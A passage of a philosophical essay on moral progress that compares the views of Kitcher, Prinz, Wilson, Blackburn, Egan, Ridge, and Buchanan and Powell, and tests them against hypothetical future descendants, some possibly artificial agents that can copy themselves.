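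In a later book chapter, Wilson explains what she means by learning by comparing morality with prudence. Someone who drinks too much may not know what the drink will do to him, or may know and not care enough about tomorrow. Moral mistakes likewise come from ignorance, including ignorance of other people's lives, and from caring too little or about the wrong things. She says she knows that slavery is wrong, and takes this to commit her to thinking that no further information or correction of her concerns would change her mind.

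Sauer objects that the analogy fails where Wilson most needs it, in explaining why a practice was wrong before anyone had established that it was. Oxygen explained combustion before anyone had heard of it because the gas was there all along. Wilson denies that there are moral facts of that kind, so it is unclear what made infanticide wrong before its wrongness was established. She could borrow the expressivist's answer and condemn Roman infanticide by our present values, but that answer doesn't draw on science.

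Her appeal to concern seems more vulnerable. A man might come to care less about foreigners and more about his family's honour, and say that he has corrected his concerns. To deny that he has learned, we have to say that he now cares about the wrong things. We can't just say that concern should always widen, since people may be right to stop worrying about the feelings of rivers. So whether a change in concern counts as learning depends partly on the moral views of the person describing it.

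### Prinz's standards from outside morality

In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Prinz argues that some moralities are better than others, even though his relativism allows that slaveholders' moral views can be true for them. He concedes that nobody can assess moralities from a standpoint above all of them, and proposes to assess them by non-moral values instead.

According to a report by UTCP, a philosophy centre at the University of Tokyo, Prinz suggests ten such standards. For instance, we should revise a rule that conflicts with our other rules or depends on false beliefs, and we should prefer rules that make society more stable or increase welfare. He counts the abolition of slavery as progress by these standards. This seems right, since slaveholders held many false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and their laws made those people miserable.

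Prinz grants that a wicked society might not care about any of the non-moral values he relies on, and that a genocidal morality could be fairly consistent. He does not claim that his standards bind everyone, but replies that "we are certainly concerned about these things", so we would not regard adopting such a morality as progress.

This is honest, but it gives up much of the advantage of using non-moral standards. Consistency and factual accuracy are the standards that people with different moralities could most easily share, and Prinz admits that consistency does not rule out genocide. Factual accuracy would not rule it out either if the killers wanted their victims' land and had no false beliefs about them. Concern for everyone's welfare does rule it out, but whether everyone's welfare counts was a large part of the dispute between abolitionists and slaveholders. Stability is a more plausible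 non-moral standard, but it would favour a caste system that has lasted a thousand years over a young democracy with frequent protests.

Other relativists base their standards of progress on what any morality is for. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, describes two such views besides Kitcher's. David Wong thinks a morality enables people to cooperate and helps each of them order conflicting inclinations. David Velleman thinks people who live together need to make sense of one another, which shared ways of life allow them to do. On either view, a community can improve by a standard that applies to its own morality, not only by an outsider's.

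Sodoma likes such accounts because they allow communities to keep improving forever without becoming alike. She argues that the assumption that all progress leads to the same place has helped Europeans justify colonial rule. Wong's and Velleman's standards are less arbitrary than a list of things we happen to care about. But the caste system is a problem here too, because people may understand one another very well if everybody knows what a potter's son will do and what a priest expects of him.

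### Who decided that everyone should take part?

Kitcher's conditions will seem fair to most of his readers, but not to someone who believes that God has entrusted moral questions to priests. That person will object that by giving everyone an equal say, Kitcher has decided the most important question before the discussion begins.

In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein finds a similar commitment in Dewey, whose ideas Kitcher follows. Dewey's account allows for many kinds of improvement in different settings, but it depends on liberal principles that he openly accepts and that seem to imply that some cultures are worse than others. Fuerstein suggests, more tentatively, that the idea of progress itself may include liberal commitments.

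Erdur's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* makes the difficulty more general. Suppose a man permissibly kills an attacker in self-defence. Someone who says the killing was permissible because it happened on a Tuesday has reached the right verdict but made a moral mistake about the reason. So any claim about why things are right or wrong is a moral claim, however abstract the reason. That includes the claim that slavery is ultimately wrong because people in an ideal conversation would reject it, and a critic could answer that slavery is wrong because of what it does to slaves. Erdur thinks the same objection applies to realists when they say that slavery is ultimately wrong because an independent moral reality makes it so. If she is right, constructivists cannot escape the difficulty by becoming realists.

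Kitcher's best reply is to admit that the choice of procedure is a moral choice but deny that this makes it arbitrary. Jürgen Habermas, who defends a similar ideal of discussion, grounds its rules in what discussion presupposes. Kitcher, by contrast, thinks that people have gradually learned how to hold moral conversations and that their idea of a good one will go on improving. Medical researchers learned in a comparable way to conceal from patients and doctors who was receiving the real drug. They adopted this practice after finding that people's hopes had distorted earlier results, rather than deriving it from first principles. Similarly, people who had discussed slavery without listening to slaves could later see what they had missed and change who took part.

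The comparison with medical research is weaker in one respect. Patients recover or die whatever the researchers believe, but a moral conversation is tested by what its later participants accept. A community that began by deferring to priests might refine its own procedure for centuries and grow more satisfied with it. Kitcher can object that the procedure left people out, but the priests would reply that those people should not take part. He would then need moral arguments to answer them, such as that the excluded have to live under the rules.

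### Case A: minds outside the conversation

The same problem is worse for the insects and simple programs that our descendants protect in Case A. Kitcher wants everyone whom a decision might affect to take part. A decision about insecticide affects both bees and rivers, but only beings with interests have a claim to take part. So we would have to know whether bees have interests before we knew whom to include, and that question is much of what the conversation was meant to settle.

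Human participants could speak for the bees, and with the best possible information they would know whatever anyone could find out about what bees feel. But Kitcher's conditions, as stated, require them only to sympathise with one another. They could know that bees suffer and still agree to ignore it without breaking any of his three rules. He could add a rule requiring sympathy for anything that can suffer, but then the conversation would protect insects only because its designers had already decided that insects matter.

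Programs might get onto the agenda too easily. A very simple program can display a request not to be deleted without wanting anything, so people who put every apparent complaint on the agenda would discuss the program and overlook bees. If people need not make progress until somebody complains, as *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* allows, then neglecting bees is not wrong until a human objects on their behalf.

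Prinz's view does not require the bees to take part in any procedure. If we already care about the pain of dogs, consistency might favour protecting bees too. Whether this change increased welfare would depend on whose welfare we counted, and he could answer that only from our existing concerns.

Wilson's advice is perhaps the most useful. She suggests asking whether whoever bears the burden of an action could reasonably accept it. We can ask this about a creature that cannot speak, though for an aphid the answer would be largely guesswork. She does not claim to know whether eating animals is wrong, but hopes that a better understanding of what it is like to be one will help. If our descendants began to protect insects because they had learned what insects feel, and nothing they learned later would make them indifferent again, she could call the change progress. But if protection made food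 scarce, they might learn how many families were going hungry and abandon it out of concern for them. Learning would then have led them both toward protection and away from it, and Wilson would probably say that there was no truth about whether they should have protected the insects.

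## Could descendants with different basic values be right where we are wrong?

The descendants in Case A extend to insects a concern that we already have for other beings. Those in Case B are consistent and better informed than we are, but they no longer value individual choice for its own sake. We might call the morality of any descendants worse than ours if they had given up something we care about, so our inclination to say this of those in Case B may not show that they are wrong.

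### Why every generation seems to improve on the last

According to a familiar objection, there is no moral progress, because each generation judges the past worse only by its own standards. For example, it is unsurprising that we are glad people have become less hostile to gay couples, since we are the people who have become less hostile.

History would look like progress towards our views even if moral views changed at random. Suppose a society has answers to a hundred yes-or-no moral questions, and each generation reverses five of them at random. A woman in this society agrees with her parents' generation on 95 questions, with her grandparents' on about 90, and with people ten generations ago on about 67. To her, history looks like steady progress towards her own views. Someone living ten generations after her will see equally steady progress towards different views, and will agree with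 her on only about 67 questions. The fact that past generations agree with us more the closer they are to our time is therefore no evidence that moral views have improved.

Holden Karnofsky replies to readers who had raised this objection in his blog post *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. He had encouraged them to make ethical choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Some answered that they did not care what future people would think of them, because future opinions would just result from more random change.

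By "moral progress" Karnofsky means changes that the reader considers improvements, not just whatever changes come next. She may consider them improvements because they bring people closer to an objective truth, or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. Karnofsky does not think morality is objective, but he still cares what a later version of himself would think if he had learned and reflected more. Similarly, he thinks taste in art is subjective but that it makes sense to talk about great art.

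This deals with part of the objection. A woman who welcomes the change in attitudes to gay couples can point to what persecution did to them, a reason that doesn't depend on the change being recent. She can also think that other recent changes were for the worse. If she preferred her own view on every question where she and her grandparents differed, she would have grounds to suspect that she was only measuring how far their views were from hers.

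In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that a later self is not always wiser. Karnofsky might have been brainwashed by then, or have talked himself into convenient conclusions. The reader thought it usually reasonable for one person to trust his future judgement, but not for a society to trust whatever its members will believe many decades from now. Perhaps moral ideas spread partly because they sound good. Ideas that sound good might mostly be good for a while, but if people increasingly chose ideas for how they sound, they could start to accept bad ones. The process that led people to accept gay couples might then produce something dreadful.

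Karnofsky replied that he had never proposed deferring to the future. He asks what he would think after doing the sorts of things he expects to lead to progress, and this may differ from what he will actually think. When he calls a change progress, he means roughly that he endorses it and would like more changes of that kind. The reader accepted this and said he too would defer to the results of some processes, though he could not say exactly which.

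So we have no reason to defer to the people in Case B just because they live after us. We would have a reason if they had reached their view in a way we trust, and to judge that, we need some idea of which ways deserve trust.

### How an expressivist can doubt herself

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn asks how an expressivist can make sense of being wrong. He admires certain qualities in someone who is forming an opinion, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people lack these qualities to some degree and hold bad opinions as a result, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when he thinks he might be wrong, he is thinking that he might change his mind if he were, say, better informed or more imaginative. He compares this to repairing a boat at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the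 sailors have to stand on some of the planks while they inspect the others.

Blackburn offers this as an account of what people are doing when they doubt their moral views, not as a definition of moral truth. Bex-Priestley explains it by imagining a hall of possible observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. Suppose you think it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003. To doubt this is to think that an observer you admire, whom he calls Irene, might disagree with you. But Irene may see room for improvement in herself and admire Jon, and if you trust Irene, you should trust her judgment of Jon too. The chain may end with someone who sees nothing to improve in themselves, or it may go on forever. Either way, your opinion about Iraq is safe if everyone beyond some point in the chain shares it.

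The chain might also fork. Irene might admire both Jon and Jerry, and each might lead you to a different person who is wise and content, but these two people might disagree about Iraq. Some observers are content only because they are stuck in their ways, so being content is not in itself a sign of being right.

### Egan's argument

Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who "aims solely to maximise the suffering of others". Caligula reasons faultlessly, and no change that he would recognise as an improvement would lead him to a different aim. Most people still think he is wrong. His mistake is a fundamental moral error, which is a mistaken moral view that someone would keep even after making every change they would recognise as an improvement.

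Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argues that quasi-realists can suspect other people of fundamental moral error but not themselves. Suppose that Marta, who disagreed with Owen about insects, accepts Blackburn's account of doubt. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Call a moral view stable if its holder would keep it through every change that she would regard as an improvement.
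2. Other people's stable views can be mistaken, as Caligula's is.
3. On Blackburn's account, one of Marta's own views is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to give it up.
4. If the view is stable, no improvement would lead her to give it up.
5. So Marta's stable views cannot be mistaken, and she can know this without examining any of them.
6. She has no such guarantee about Owen, because the changes that he regards as improvements may not be improvements.
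7. But there is no kind of moral error to which other people are liable and from which Marta has a guarantee of being free.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict step 7. Egan thinks step 7 is an important part of how people ordinarily think about morality, and concludes that quasi-realists cannot keep their promise to leave this way of thinking intact. Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon have endorsed versions of this objection.

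If the argument works, Case B looks like a problem for expressivists. Suppose Marta values individual choice, and no change she would call an improvement would lead her to give up that value. She could think that her descendants were cut off from the moral truth, but she could never wonder whether she was. Her descendants could also think that she was cut off from it.

### What the replies give up

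Blackburn replied in 2009 that the argument confuses changes Marta would regard as improvements, as in step 1, with changes that really are improvements, as in step 4. He accepts that a view is true if no real improvement would undermine it. But he argues that a view could survive every change Marta could recognise as an improvement and still be false, because she might not recognise the change she needs. A man who grew up despising sympathy as a weakness, for example, would not see becoming more sympathetic as an improvement.

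Sebastian Köhler (2015) thinks this misses the difficulty. An expressivist has to say which state of mind Marta is in when she thinks, "This view of mine is stable, but it might be mistaken." She apparently believes that no change she regards as an improvement would lead her to give up the view. She also believes that certain changes she approves of might lead her to give it up. But the changes she approves of are the ones she regards as improvements, so her state of mind is inconsistent. She can think the same about Owen without inconsistency, because she need not approve of what he would call improvements.

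Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, agrees with Köhler that Blackburn's reply is not enough, but thinks that Marta's state of mind is consistent after all. He is extremely confident that if he dropped his pen it would fall. He also allows that he might drop it and it might not fall, because he is not completely certain that no fairy will hold it up. "Would" describes what happens in circumstances much like the actual ones, while "might" covers everything he has not entirely ruled out. In the same way, Marta can believe that she would never give up her view, however much she learned, and still allow that she might encounter something that would rightly lead her to give it up. Ridge gives the example of his own belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He cannot think of any evidence against it, but allows that this may be because he lacks imagination.

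Ridge then strengthens the argument on Egan's behalf by supposing Marta is certain that no possible series of improvements could change her mind. He concedes that an expressivist who is that certain must think herself immune to error, though she need not think the same of other people who are just as certain. But he replies that nobody should be so certain, because intelligent people have argued that nothing is really good, and it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight. The smugness would therefore come from Marta's certainty, not her expressivism. Ridge admits that his solution requires an expressivist account of degrees of confidence in moral claims, and he assumes that someone can supply one.

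Bex-Priestley thinks this is still not enough. Marta may not be certain that any of her views are stable, but one of them might be, and she can ask what would follow if it were. He argues that an expressivist must accept that, necessarily, if her judgement is stable, it is true. A realist can reject this. So a realist can say something about morality that an expressivist cannot, and quasi-realism has failed in its original aim.

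He doesn't mind much. Marta can still doubt each of her moral views and think that others are better at moral thinking than she is. But she cannot consistently think that she has a false view and is beyond correction. He even considers this an advantage over realism. Realists have to explain why they have access to the moral facts and Caligula does not, while expressivists can answer "we think it because we must".

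This seems more like a comfort than an argument. If Caligula were an expressivist, he too would have to think his stable views were true, and would be just as reassured. Bex-Priestley adds that he trusts himself because he has certain features that make him a fairly decent inquirer, and that Caligula lacks them. But he picked out those features by his own standards, and Caligula would do the same.

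Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, thinks smugness is a vice people show in moral conversations. A quasi-realist avoids it by showing the people who disagree with him as much humility as he expects from them. This is good advice for Marta and Owen, who can talk to each other. It is harder to follow with the people in Case B, because we cannot read their books, though they have read ours.

Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, finds all these replies inadequate and tries to say what it is for a moral judgement to be correct if there are no moral facts for it to describe. He calls one moral outlook accessible from another if a series of changes leads from the second to the first, each an improvement by the standards of the outlook it alters. Suppose Marta keeps improving her outlook in this way. She may reach a point after which no further improvements would change her mind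 about the value of choice, whether she believes in it or not. Otherwise, some further series of improvements would always change her mind, however often she has already changed it.

Two people who start from different outlooks may settle permanently on opposite views. Gamester answers the charge of smugness by saying that when reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it can be indeterminate which of them is right. If so, Marta need not think that she is safe from an error the other person has made. But then a question that matters to both of them may have no answer. Much also depends on which outlooks count as reasonable, and Caligula's presumably does not.

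### Keeping our values without freezing them

Everyone in this debate agrees that a person's values include views about how her values should change. Marta, for example, cares about insects, but she also wants to learn more and to be consistent. Preserving our values therefore doesn't require stopping moral change. If our values favour changing our minds in response to evidence, then preserving them includes continuing to do so. On this view, we would destroy our morality only if we forgot which kinds of change are improvements. Abolitionists who persuaded people by describing the lives of slaves were, on this view, appealing to values their listeners already had.

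The difficulty is that a series of improvements can take a community far from its original values. Imagine a community that values individual choice for its own sake. It lets people ask expert advisers to choose their jobs for them, which seems harmless because asking is itself a choice. The advisers choose well, and after some years they choose for everyone who does not object. A generation later hardly anyone objects, the few who do usually regret it, and the community abolishes the right to object.

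Ridge distinguishes three ways of deciding whether the steps in such a series are improvements. We can judge each step by the standards people held at the beginning, when they took that step, or at the end. The founders of this community would call the last step a loss. The people who took each step thought it was an improvement, and the people at the end approve of every step.

Ridge prefers to judge each step by the standards of its time, because if a view survives every such series of steps, its holder has no rational way to abandon it. This suits his purpose, which is to understand how a single person could be mistaken, but it seems too permissive as a way of preserving values over centuries. Each step helps shape the standards used to judge the next, so a long series of small, approved changes could lead almost anywhere. But judging by the founders' standards is too strict, because it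 prevents anyone from correcting the founders. A slaveholding society that dismissed what slaves said about slavery would never have counted listening to them as an improvement. Judging by the standards of the people at the end is worthless, since anyone content with their own values would pass.

It seems sensible to let later generations revise the standards too, and to ask whether each revision came from learning something or only from getting used to something. In the example, the community learned that people regretted objecting, and the founders might have taken that seriously. Hardly anyone objected, but that may show only that people had got used to being told what to do.

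### Case B: the descendants have discovered something

Suppose our descendants stopped valuing choice for its own sake because of what they learned by following millions of people from birth to death. They found that what people choose depends almost entirely on accidents, such as which option they came across first. They also found that when someone else secretly picks a person's work or friends, she soon believes she picked them herself and defends them as warmly as if she had.

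Many of us value choice because we think a person's choices express who she is. If the discovery is sound, that belief is largely false, and our own values give us a reason to care less about choice. Blackburn could then say that our present view might not survive better information, and Karnofsky's question would be what he would think after learning the same thing.

*Science-informed normativity*, an essay on a philosophical blog, describes how people's values can change when they adopt better concepts for understanding the world. For example, an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure might be convinced by Parfit's argument that being the same person over time is a matter of degree, so he no longer has a single future self to care about. If he is reasonable, he will begin to care somewhat about the experiences of other people who are partly him. He has worked out what his old value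 amounts to now that he understands himself better, rather than replacing it with an unrelated one. Our descendants might similarly say that they had worked out what valuing choice amounts to.

But a discovery doesn't always show how to revise a value. In another of the essay's examples, two people make great sacrifices to avoid coercing others. They come to think of a mind as made up of parts that want different things, and ask whether one part is coercing the others when it uses guilt to push them around. One person decides that only coercion of other people matters, while the other also stops forcing herself to do things. Similarly, one person who learned what our descendants had learned might conclude that choice never mattered in itself, while another might conclude that people need a better education so that their choices will express who they are.

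So our values might permit our descendants' change without requiring it. Even so, nearly every account can call the change progress. A realist can say the discovery brought our descendants closer to the moral truth. The discovery also gave them better factual information, which Kitcher, Buchanan and Powell all want people to have when they judge, and it removed a false belief, which Prinz would welcome. Wilson could call the change learning if it is hard to imagine someone making the same discovery and coming to value choice more. But the example of the person who wants better education suggests that this is not so hard to imagine.

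Someone may object that if a discovery about psychology could change our minds, choice was never a basic value for us, because it depended on our belief about self-expression. This is right, but it is also a reason for modesty, since we do not know which of our values are basic until they are tested. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* explains how a person can be uncertain about this without being a realist. She can be right or wrong about her idealised values, which are what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. Marta may be sure that she now values choice for its own sake, but mistaken in thinking that she would still value it that way if she knew more.

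### Case B: nothing explains the difference

Now suppose there was no such discovery. We would still value choice for its own sake even if we knew everything our descendants know and were as imaginative and consistent as they are. They know everything about us and still do not value it that way, and neither side has made a mistake that the other could point out.

Realists can most easily say that this change might be progress, because our descendants may have found a moral fact that we would never find. But by the same reasoning they may have lost sight of one that we can see, and no argument or evidence that either side would accept could show which had happened.

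An expressivist who still values choice after hearing all this cannot call the change progress, because calling it progress means endorsing it. Ridge would let her say that she might be mistaken, as long as she was not absolutely certain, but she would still judge that her descendants had regressed. If she came to admire how they had formed their view, and wished she had formed hers the same way, she might come to agree with them. But she would then have discovered that her own view was unstable, and the case in question is one where nothing she recognised as an improvement could change her mind.

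Bex-Priestley sets out three positions that an expressivist could take on such a disagreement. She could believe that everyone would agree if they all kept improving, and so deny that the case could happen. She could say that moral truth is relative to where a person's own improvements would lead, so our descendants are right by their path and we are right by ours. The change would then be only drift, but she would also have to say that Caligula was right by his path. Bex-Priestley rejects this and takes the third position, that people as settled as Caligula can be wrong. He adds that he would have to inspect everyone he meets, including his own future self, to find out whether they were like Caligula. If he valued choice and his view was stable, he would have to say that our descendants were wrong. Gamester could say that there is no determinate answer, provided that both outlooks are reasonable,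 which seems to fit well with neither side being to blame.

Constructivists disagree about this case. Korsgaard thinks there are things anyone must accept in order to act. If respect for other people's choices is one of them, our descendants are inconsistent, even though nobody has noticed. Street starts from the values a person already has, so she would presumably say that we have a reason to protect choice which our descendants lack, and that neither side is mistaken. Wilson would find that neither side has learned anything, and would probably say that neither view is true.

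Kitcher and Prinz can still call the change progress, because they judge it by something other than the values in dispute. Kitcher would not be satisfied just because nobody complained about having others choose for them, just as he would not be if people had learned not to mind robbery. But he would have grounds for calling the change progress if living this way did not thwart people, whatever they happened to want, and if they responded better to one another's wishes than they used to. However, he also wants ethics to widen the range of lives open to people, and he may regard choosing one's own plans as part of living well. Prinz would ask whether the new morality made people happier or their society more stable, and he might well conclude that it did.

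But Marta could accept all this and still object. She may agree that people now respond better to one another's wishes, or are happier, and still think these gains were not worth what people gave up for them. Kitcher and Prinz would have to persuade her to care more about wishes or happiness than about choice, and we have supposed that nothing she recognises as an improvement would persuade her. Any standard that favours her descendants in this case will therefore leave out, or give less weight to, something she thinks matters.

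Buchanan and Powell take a middle position. Our descendants meet their conditions for reliable judgement very well, which is a reason to take our descendants' view seriously. But in this version of the case, we would keep our own view under the same conditions, so the conditions don't favour either side. Buchanan and Powell can still judge the parts of the change separately. If our descendants choose work for one another so well that few people are miserable in their jobs, that is an improvement even Marta can recognise. Their indifference to whether people chose their own work is a loss by the best standard we now have. Buchanan and Powell would add that this standard may be mistaken, but they could not tell Marta what would show that it was.

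## Do standards drawn from human life apply to descendants with other needs or more power?

The descendants in Case B did no obvious harm, which made it hard to say whether they were wrong. Those in Case C take their neighbours' land. Their rules serve everyone they cover, but they cover only those with the power to help or harm. Most of us would call this worse than the morality we profess. Yet on one reading of Kitcher, these descendants are very good at what human beings invented ethics to do.

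### Avoiding trouble and remedying failures

Kitcher's claim that ethics began as a remedy for altruism failures could mean two things, as Buchanan argues in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*. Perhaps ethics was for avoiding the trouble these failures caused, such as quarrels, violence and time spent making peace, and remedying the failures was only a means to that end. Or perhaps ethics was for remedying the failures themselves, whether or not they caused the group any trouble.

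Suppose a tyrant takes most of the grain and hangs anyone who complains. If the hangings work, there is little open conflict and the farmers go on farming, so the tyrant can ignore their wishes without the usual consequences. Kitcher says that this kind of rule treats only the symptoms and is not part of the ethical project. He can say so only if ethics is for remedying the failure to respond to others' wishes, and not just its consequences.

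Buchanan thinks this leaves Kitcher with a dilemma. Kitcher wants to explain how ethics arose from something that was not yet ethical. If people at first wanted only to avoid trouble, they needed no moral views. But Kitcher must then explain how they came to care about remedying the failures for its own sake, and Buchanan finds no such explanation in *The Ethical Project*. If people wanted from the start to take account of everybody's wishes, they already had something very like the moral commitment Kitcher set out to explain.

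Buchanan suspects that Kitcher overlooked the difference because it would not have mattered in the early bands he describes. A small band needs every adult, so any adult can credibly threaten to stop cooperating and in effect has a veto over the rules. The band can therefore avoid trouble only by taking account of what everyone wants. But Kitcher agrees that people have not lived in such equality for thousands of years. Once some people can ignore others without suffering for it, it matters a great deal which function ethics has.

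Buchanan also doubts that threats were ever equal. Women have a low standing in many of the societies used as models of early human life. A poor hunter may have needed the band more than it needed him, while the others may have put up with a lot from their best warrior. Kitcher replies that the evidence about women is controversial, points to accounts of the lives of !Kung women, and argues that groups of around eighty people had to stay united against their rivals. If Buchanan is right, even the first rules may have favoured the people the band needed most.

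### Kitcher's reply

Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts*, answers that Buchanan has misunderstood altruism failure, which Kitcher does not define as falling short of some ideal, such as giving weight to everybody's wishes. In early human life, people's limited responsiveness to one another spoiled so many different activities that dealing with each quarrel separately would not have been enough, which is why he compares it to an infection. People had to negotiate how much weight each person's wishes should have. They ended up considering every member of the band because they needed every member.

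This answers part of the dilemma. We can identify limited responsiveness as a cause of trouble without any view about what people owe one another, just as we can identify an infection without deciding who deserves treatment. So Kitcher's history need not begin with a moral commitment.

The reply also explains what is wrong with many tyrannies. A ruler who depends on frightened farmers has to pay guards to watch them, and the farmers will hide grain and work no harder than they must. Buchanan suggests that Kitcher could have argued similarly that societies which suppress their members' wishes tend to do worse than others. This would give the powerful a reason to address the underlying problem as well as its symptoms.

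Kitcher regards hierarchy as a distortion of the ethical project. He thinks that people conducted the project as equals for most of its history, and that inequality grew during roughly the last ten thousand years, as they domesticated animals and formed larger societies. But the age of an arrangement does not show that later departures from it are distortions. English lost most of its case endings in the Middle Ages, and that did not make modern English a distortion of the language. To call hierarchy a distortion, Kitcher has to show that taking account of everyone was part of what ethics was for, not just a result of the circumstances in which it began.

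His reply here depends heavily on people needing one another. He gives three reasons why the early bands had to consider all their members: the members needed one another, altruism failures could arise between any two of them, and their limited altruism often gave way to other motives. The last two reasons would make failures common in almost any group, but only mutual need makes a failure a problem for both sides. If a strong person ignores the wishes of someone she will never need, that is still an altruism failure, but only the weaker person suffers from it.

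Kitcher could extend his medical comparison to this case. Some people carry typhoid without feeling ill, and infect others by cooking for them. We want a carrier to accept treatment for the sake of the people who eat her food, but we want this because we already care about them. Buchanan similarly says that we must settle who has moral status before we can ask how to satisfy conflicting desires, since status determines whose desires count.

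### Case C: what Kitcher can say

If ethics is for avoiding the trouble that altruism failures cause, the change that produced the morality of Case C looks like great progress. The descendants seldom cheat one another, and they live in peace. Their neighbours cannot disturb that peace, so ignoring them causes the descendants no trouble. The descendants do not even have to control their neighbours, as a tyrant would, because they want their land and not their labour. If they began to respect their neighbours' claims to the land, they would lose something useful without avoiding any trouble, so by this standard the reform would be regress.

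If ethics is for making people more responsive to others, taking land from people who want to keep it is a failure. The descendants may respond to one another more strongly and reliably than we do, but their altruism is narrow in range. Kitcher recognises three possibilities when a change brings both gains and losses, which Sodoma quotes from *The Ethical Project*. One side may clearly outweigh the other, we may be able to separate the progressive parts from the regressive ones, or the two may be too mixed up for either judgment. In Case C, the parts seem easy to separate. The descendants' honesty with one another is progress, while their abandonment of everybody else is regress from a morality that gave outsiders some protection. If they have ruined a great many neighbours, the loss may outweigh the gain.

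But the earliest ethics, as Kitcher describes it, was rather like Case C. People made rules for members of their own band, who could all help or harm one another, and extended some protection to outsiders when they began to trade with them. The descendants in Case C also deal with one another as equals and take account of every member, so it is hard to call their morality a distortion of the original project. They lack the protections for outsiders that people added later. If people added those protections because they needed outsiders, Kitcher has to explain why descendants who no longer need outsiders should keep them.

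Kitcher answers that we now live among "dramatically enlarged causal dependencies", which call for wider responsiveness. He includes future generations, so he is not thinking only of mutual need. People born in 2300 will depend on what we do, but we do not depend on them. If we should respond to them because we affect their lives, the descendants in Case C should respond to their neighbours for the same reason.

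This principle is attractive, but it goes beyond the problem that the first bands faced. Kitcher offers it as a proposal for continuing the ethical project and says that such proposals need other people's endorsement, which the descendants in Case C could decline to give. He also could not easily appeal to their interests. Buchanan objects that, even today, the richest people are very good at protecting themselves from the costs of inequality. The descendants in Case C are even better at it.

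Kitcher does not claim that history tends to correct such failures. Like Dewey, he thinks much past progress depended on lucky shifts in power, which made the voices of excluded people "too loud to ignore". The neighbours in Case C have no prospect of being heard unless the descendants come to care about them for some other reason.

### Verdicts that do not depend on mutual need

Buchanan and Powell can condemn Case C more directly. Its descendants have a strategic morality, on which a being without the power to help or harm cannot be treated unjustly. They might feel sorry for their neighbours and leave them a valley to live in. This would be kinder than leaving them nothing, but it would be charity, which traditionally lets the giver choose whom to help and how much. The descendants could take the valley back without thinking they had wronged anyone. Buchanan and Powell report a similar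 view from before abolition, when many people thought a slaveholder could be guilty of cruelty to slaves but not of violating their rights. Buchanan and Powell count the recognition that everyone has a claim to justice as a major advance.

In his earlier paper, Buchanan explains why he thinks the rejection of strategic morality was such an important kind of progress. He says the modern human rights movement grew out of horror at Nazism, which valued individuals only for what they contributed to the nation, and whose followers called some people "useless eaters". He thinks the Nazis' treatment of these people shows where such a view can lead. By that standard, descendants who return to a strategic morality have regressed, however well they treat one another.

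This verdict does not depend on human needs. Buchanan and Powell say that a being might matter because it can feel, or reason, or form and pursue its own idea of a good life. A mind without childhood or old age could have these capacities and recognise them in others. Such a mind might instead protect us because we made it, much as some abolitionists thought slaves had rights because all human beings are God's children. Buchanan and Powell would call this reason neither strategic nor subject-centred. It rests on our relationship to our descendants, and it might do nothing for animals.

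Buchanan and Powell would also distrust the descendants' good opinion of their own morality, because powerful people tend to misjudge those they never have to answer to, and these descendants never have to answer to their neighbours. *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell 2016) proposes that people develop exclusive moralities in response to signs of threat from outsiders. But this does not explain Case C, where the descendants have nothing to fear from anyone they exclude. Making them safer would not help. Someone would have to persuade them that weak neighbours matter, and could not start by correcting a mistake about danger, because they are not making one.

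Marta and Owen, who disagreed about insects, would probably agree that Case C is regress. The neighbours can suffer, which matters to Marta, and they have hopes for the future, which matters to Owen. An expressivist would say that both oppose the descendants' morality. Marta and Owen could also criticise how the descendants decide who matters. If the neighbours acquired a powerful weapon and the descendants granted them full rights the next day, the neighbours' hopes and sufferings would be the same as before. To Marta, the descendants would resemble the slaveholder who grows surer that slavery is just when the price of cotton rises.

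The descendants could reply that power is what ought to matter, and that they have applied this rule consistently. An expressivist can still say they are wrong, but appealing to co-ordination will not help her, because they already co-ordinate with everyone whose help they need. She has to say that she favours wider co-ordination that includes the weak.

For constructivists, much depends on who takes part in the procedure. Kitcher's later account of moral conversation includes everyone a decision might affect. The neighbours in Case C, unlike bees, could speak for themselves, and they would object to losing their land. But a constructivist who modelled the procedure on a bargain, in which participants can use whatever power they have, would probably approve the descendants' rules. Street would presumably say that the descendants have a reason to change only if it follows from values they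 already hold. Wilson could ask whether the people who bear the burden could reasonably accept it, and they plainly could not. Prinz's standards give a less definite answer, because the new morality is stable and consistent, but whether it increases welfare depends on whether the neighbours' welfare counts.

Korsgaard's constructivism depends least on the facts of human life. Artificial descendants also act, so her argument from what acting requires would apply to them if it works at all. The difficult step is showing that anyone who values their own capacity to choose must also value everybody else's. If that step is sound, the descendants in Case C are inconsistent in ignoring their neighbours, even if they never need those neighbours. If it is not, they can take the land without being irrational.

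### Agents that can copy themselves

Besides being more powerful than their neighbours, the descendants may have needs unlike ours. Kitcher counts something as a problem if it would thwart almost any human being. He allows for a few exceptions, such as some severely autistic children, whom he compares to people who are deaf or colour-blind. Artificial descendants would not be exceptions of this kind, because they would not be human. They might also make up most of the population, and different things might thwart them.

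An agent might save a copy of itself every night. If someone destroyed it at noon, it could restart from the copy and lose only the morning. A rule against killing matters to us largely because death is final. It would matter much less to this agent, which would care far more about a rule against tampering with its saved copies. If the agent could run a thousand copies at once, it could easily win a vote in which each copy counted. If it made a promise before copying itself, someone would have to decide whether all the copies had to keep it.

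These agents would need unfamiliar rules, but they would need them for the same reason humans need rules, because they would want different things and depend on one another to get them. Even two copies of the same agent would have different experiences and might soon disagree. If one copy kept all the electricity for itself, that would be an altruism failure in much the same sense as an ape refusing to share fruit.

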